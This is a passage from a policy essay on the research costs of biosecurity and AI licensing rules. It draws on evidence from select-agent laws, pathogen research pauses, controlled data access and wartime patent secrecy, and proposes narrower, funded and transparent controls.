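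The 1985 policy leaves little room between open and classified research, where the Biosecurity Data Levels would create several tiers. Researchers have good reason to distrust vague intermediate labels, which can end up restricting harmless work. But classifying dangerous viral data would exclude nearly every biologist, so managed access is the less restrictive option. The policy allows statutory restrictions, so Congress could create the tiers without abandoning it.

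### What oversight has cost elsewhere

No country has licensed AI training for long enough to measure the effect on research, so the best evidence comes from biology and from wartime secrecy.

After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened the rules on select agents. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared publications on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus before and after the change, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the rules, as a control. Both select agents had more papers and more authors after 2002, but each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in research funding.

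That increase probably overstates the effect of the rules. The government sharply increased biodefence funding after the attacks, and some of the money paid for facilities and long projects that would not produce papers for years. Research on the comparison bacterium had no similar surge in funding. But the study can't count the scientists who avoided the field because of the rules, so its figures may omit part of the effect.

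The pause on some pathogen experiments was a blunter measure. On 17 October 2014 the government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers to pause existing work voluntarily. The pause initially affected about 21 projects funded by the NIH, which later exempted at least ten of them. It ended in December 2017. No study appears to have measured what research was lost, and an estimate based on so few projects would be unreliable. Exempting about half of the projects suggests that the pause was too broad at first.

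Researchers have published a lot of work using controlled-access genetic data. *Data use under the NIH GWAS data sharing policy and future directions* (Paltoo et al., 2014) reports that the NIH approved 2,221 investigators from 41 countries to use data from 304 studies, and that their work led to 924 publications. These figures don't show how many papers open access would have produced, or how many people gave up on applying. Delays also affect researchers with short-term funding more, since a three-month wait takes up 5% of a five-year grant but 12.5% of a two-year research post.

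Secrecy can slow later work by others. Gross (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied more than 11,000 American patent applications that officials placed under secrecy orders during the Second World War. The orders kept the inventions out of public view but reduced the number of later inventions that built on them. Most AI controls would allow approved researchers some access, so their effect should be smaller.

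| Regime | Evidence | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Select-agent rules | Funding per paper rose two to five times | Funding surged at the same time |
| Pause of 2014–2017 | About 21 projects stopped, at least ten later exempted | Nobody measured the lost research |
| Controlled genetic data | 2,221 approved investigators, 924 publications | No comparison with open access |
| Wartime patent secrecy | Fewer later inventions | Total secrecy, not managed access |

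### Who bears the cost

A fixed review cost is hardest on small projects. The university group's 13-hour training run would cost about $39 in chip time. If two reviewers each spent three days on the application, at $800 a day, the review would cost $4,800, more than 120 times the cost of the run. A training run on the scale of GPT-5 would cost about $138 million at the same price per chip-hour, so even a review 100 times as expensive would add less than 0.4%. Universities also have to pay people to prepare applications and keep records, which grants often don't cover.

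*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) supports licensing but warns that overbroad rules could entrench a handful of powerful companies. Smaller developers raised a similar complaint about the unpublished federal framework of August 2026. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that only a few companies attended the officials' briefing on the framework. According to a person familiar with the briefing, even those companies did not get clear definitions of "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

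Exemption from the framework could both help and hurt makers of open-weight models. Tech Policy Press attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. In an open letter, Microsoft (2026) and other supporters of open weights argue that American leadership depends on a broad, open ecosystem more than on any single frontier model. Yet some makers of open-weight models told Nolan that exemption could hurt them, because customers might prefer a closed model that the government had reviewed. Officials should therefore at least let open-weight developers volunteer for review.

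The June directive affected small companies directly. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a lawsuit by an American legal-technology company with Canadian developers. The directive targeted foreign nationals, but Anthropic responded by removing the models for every user. Harvard Law Review notes that the complaint relies partly on a federal protection for "informational materials" that limits the president's power to impose sanctions.

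Rules based on nationality would be especially damaging to AI research because so many researchers come from abroad. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. Place of study is an imperfect guide to nationality, and some of these people are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the deemed-export rules don't cover. But a laboratory that has to check each colleague's status before sharing a result may leave foreign researchers out of a project. Checking individuals for specific risks would cost more per person but exclude fewer innocent people.

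Controls can harm defenders by delaying tools they need. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that a model able to find software flaws can help banks, utilities and hospitals repair them. An early version of Executive Order 14409 allowed a 90-day review. Epoch AI estimated in October that the best open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, so a 90-day wait would have used nearly half the defenders' head start. The order's 30-day limit uses about a sixth. Meeting that limit may be difficult because one of the agencies responsible for testing has lost a third of its staff.

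### The cost of waiting for an accident

Leaving dangerous work uncontrolled also puts research at risk. The select-agent laws followed the anthrax attacks, and the 2014 pause came after accidents in federal laboratories that summer. Legislators and officials have little time after a crisis to distinguish dangerous projects from useful ones. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that planned data controls would be better for science than the improvised rules that might otherwise appear.

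A rough calculation shows when planned controls would be worth their cost to research. Suppose a permit system delays 100 projects a year by one month each, which costs about 8.3 project-years. If an accident led to a three-year ban on the same projects, the loss would be 300 project-years. The permits would save research time overall if they lowered the yearly chance of such a ban by more than

8.3 ÷ 300 ≈ 2.8 percentage points

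The permits would be worthwhile at a smaller reduction if the calculation included the people an accident might harm. But nobody knows how much permits would lower the risk, and a ban with generous exemptions would stop less research than this one. If only 100 project-years were lost, the permits would have to lower the yearly chance by 8.3 percentage points to be worthwhile. The argument is therefore much stronger for controls on a few clearly dangerous projects than for a permit for every large model.

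### Reducing the cost

Narrowing a rule's scope is the most valuable remedy because it burdens research less and makes the rule easier to defend in court. Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* (2024) reports that Johns Hopkins University wanted any controls on open weights limited to high-consequence threats such as biosecurity. The university did not want controls immediately but urged the government to prepare them. Narrow data controls could even help open development. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that developers would have less reason to keep general biological models closed if the data needed for dangerous fine-tuning were secure.

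Exemptions should depend on how dangerous the work is. A blanket exemption for universities would exempt the academic group most likely to build a dangerous biological model by accident, but still restrict a small company doing safer work. An outbreak exemption is easier to justify, provided it starts automatically, as the COVID-19 example showed. Officials could also give a laboratory annual approval for a class of low-risk projects, so that it wouldn't need a new permit for every fine-tune.

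Public criteria would let researchers predict whether they needed approval. They would also show evaders where the limits were, but officials could still keep some test questions secret. The unpublished August framework shows the problem with secret criteria. OpenAI said it first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, and reports of official approval for a wider launch followed 12 days later. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) warns that secrecy would let officials favour a political ally or a company they had invested in. It calls for mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override.

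An override would be too slow and too political for ordinary permits, but it could be a useful check on an order affecting a whole industry. Individual applicants need a fast appeal more than an override, because even a favourable decision is of little use to a doctoral student if it takes a year.

Secure facilities would help only if they were funded. Bloomfield and colleagues want government investment to accompany restrictions on the highest data tiers. They note that the hardware for confidential computing is not widely available to academics. Chip time for a small biological model is cheap, so most of the money would have to go to secure systems, technical support and people who check results before release. If users had to pay instead, poorer universities might have to stop the research while wealthy ones could continue.

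Expiry dates suit emergency orders, because officials must then produce new evidence to keep a project halted. They are riskier for a whole licensing law, which could lapse during an unrelated dispute in Congress. Compute thresholds go out of date quickly, so they need more frequent review than the rest of the law.
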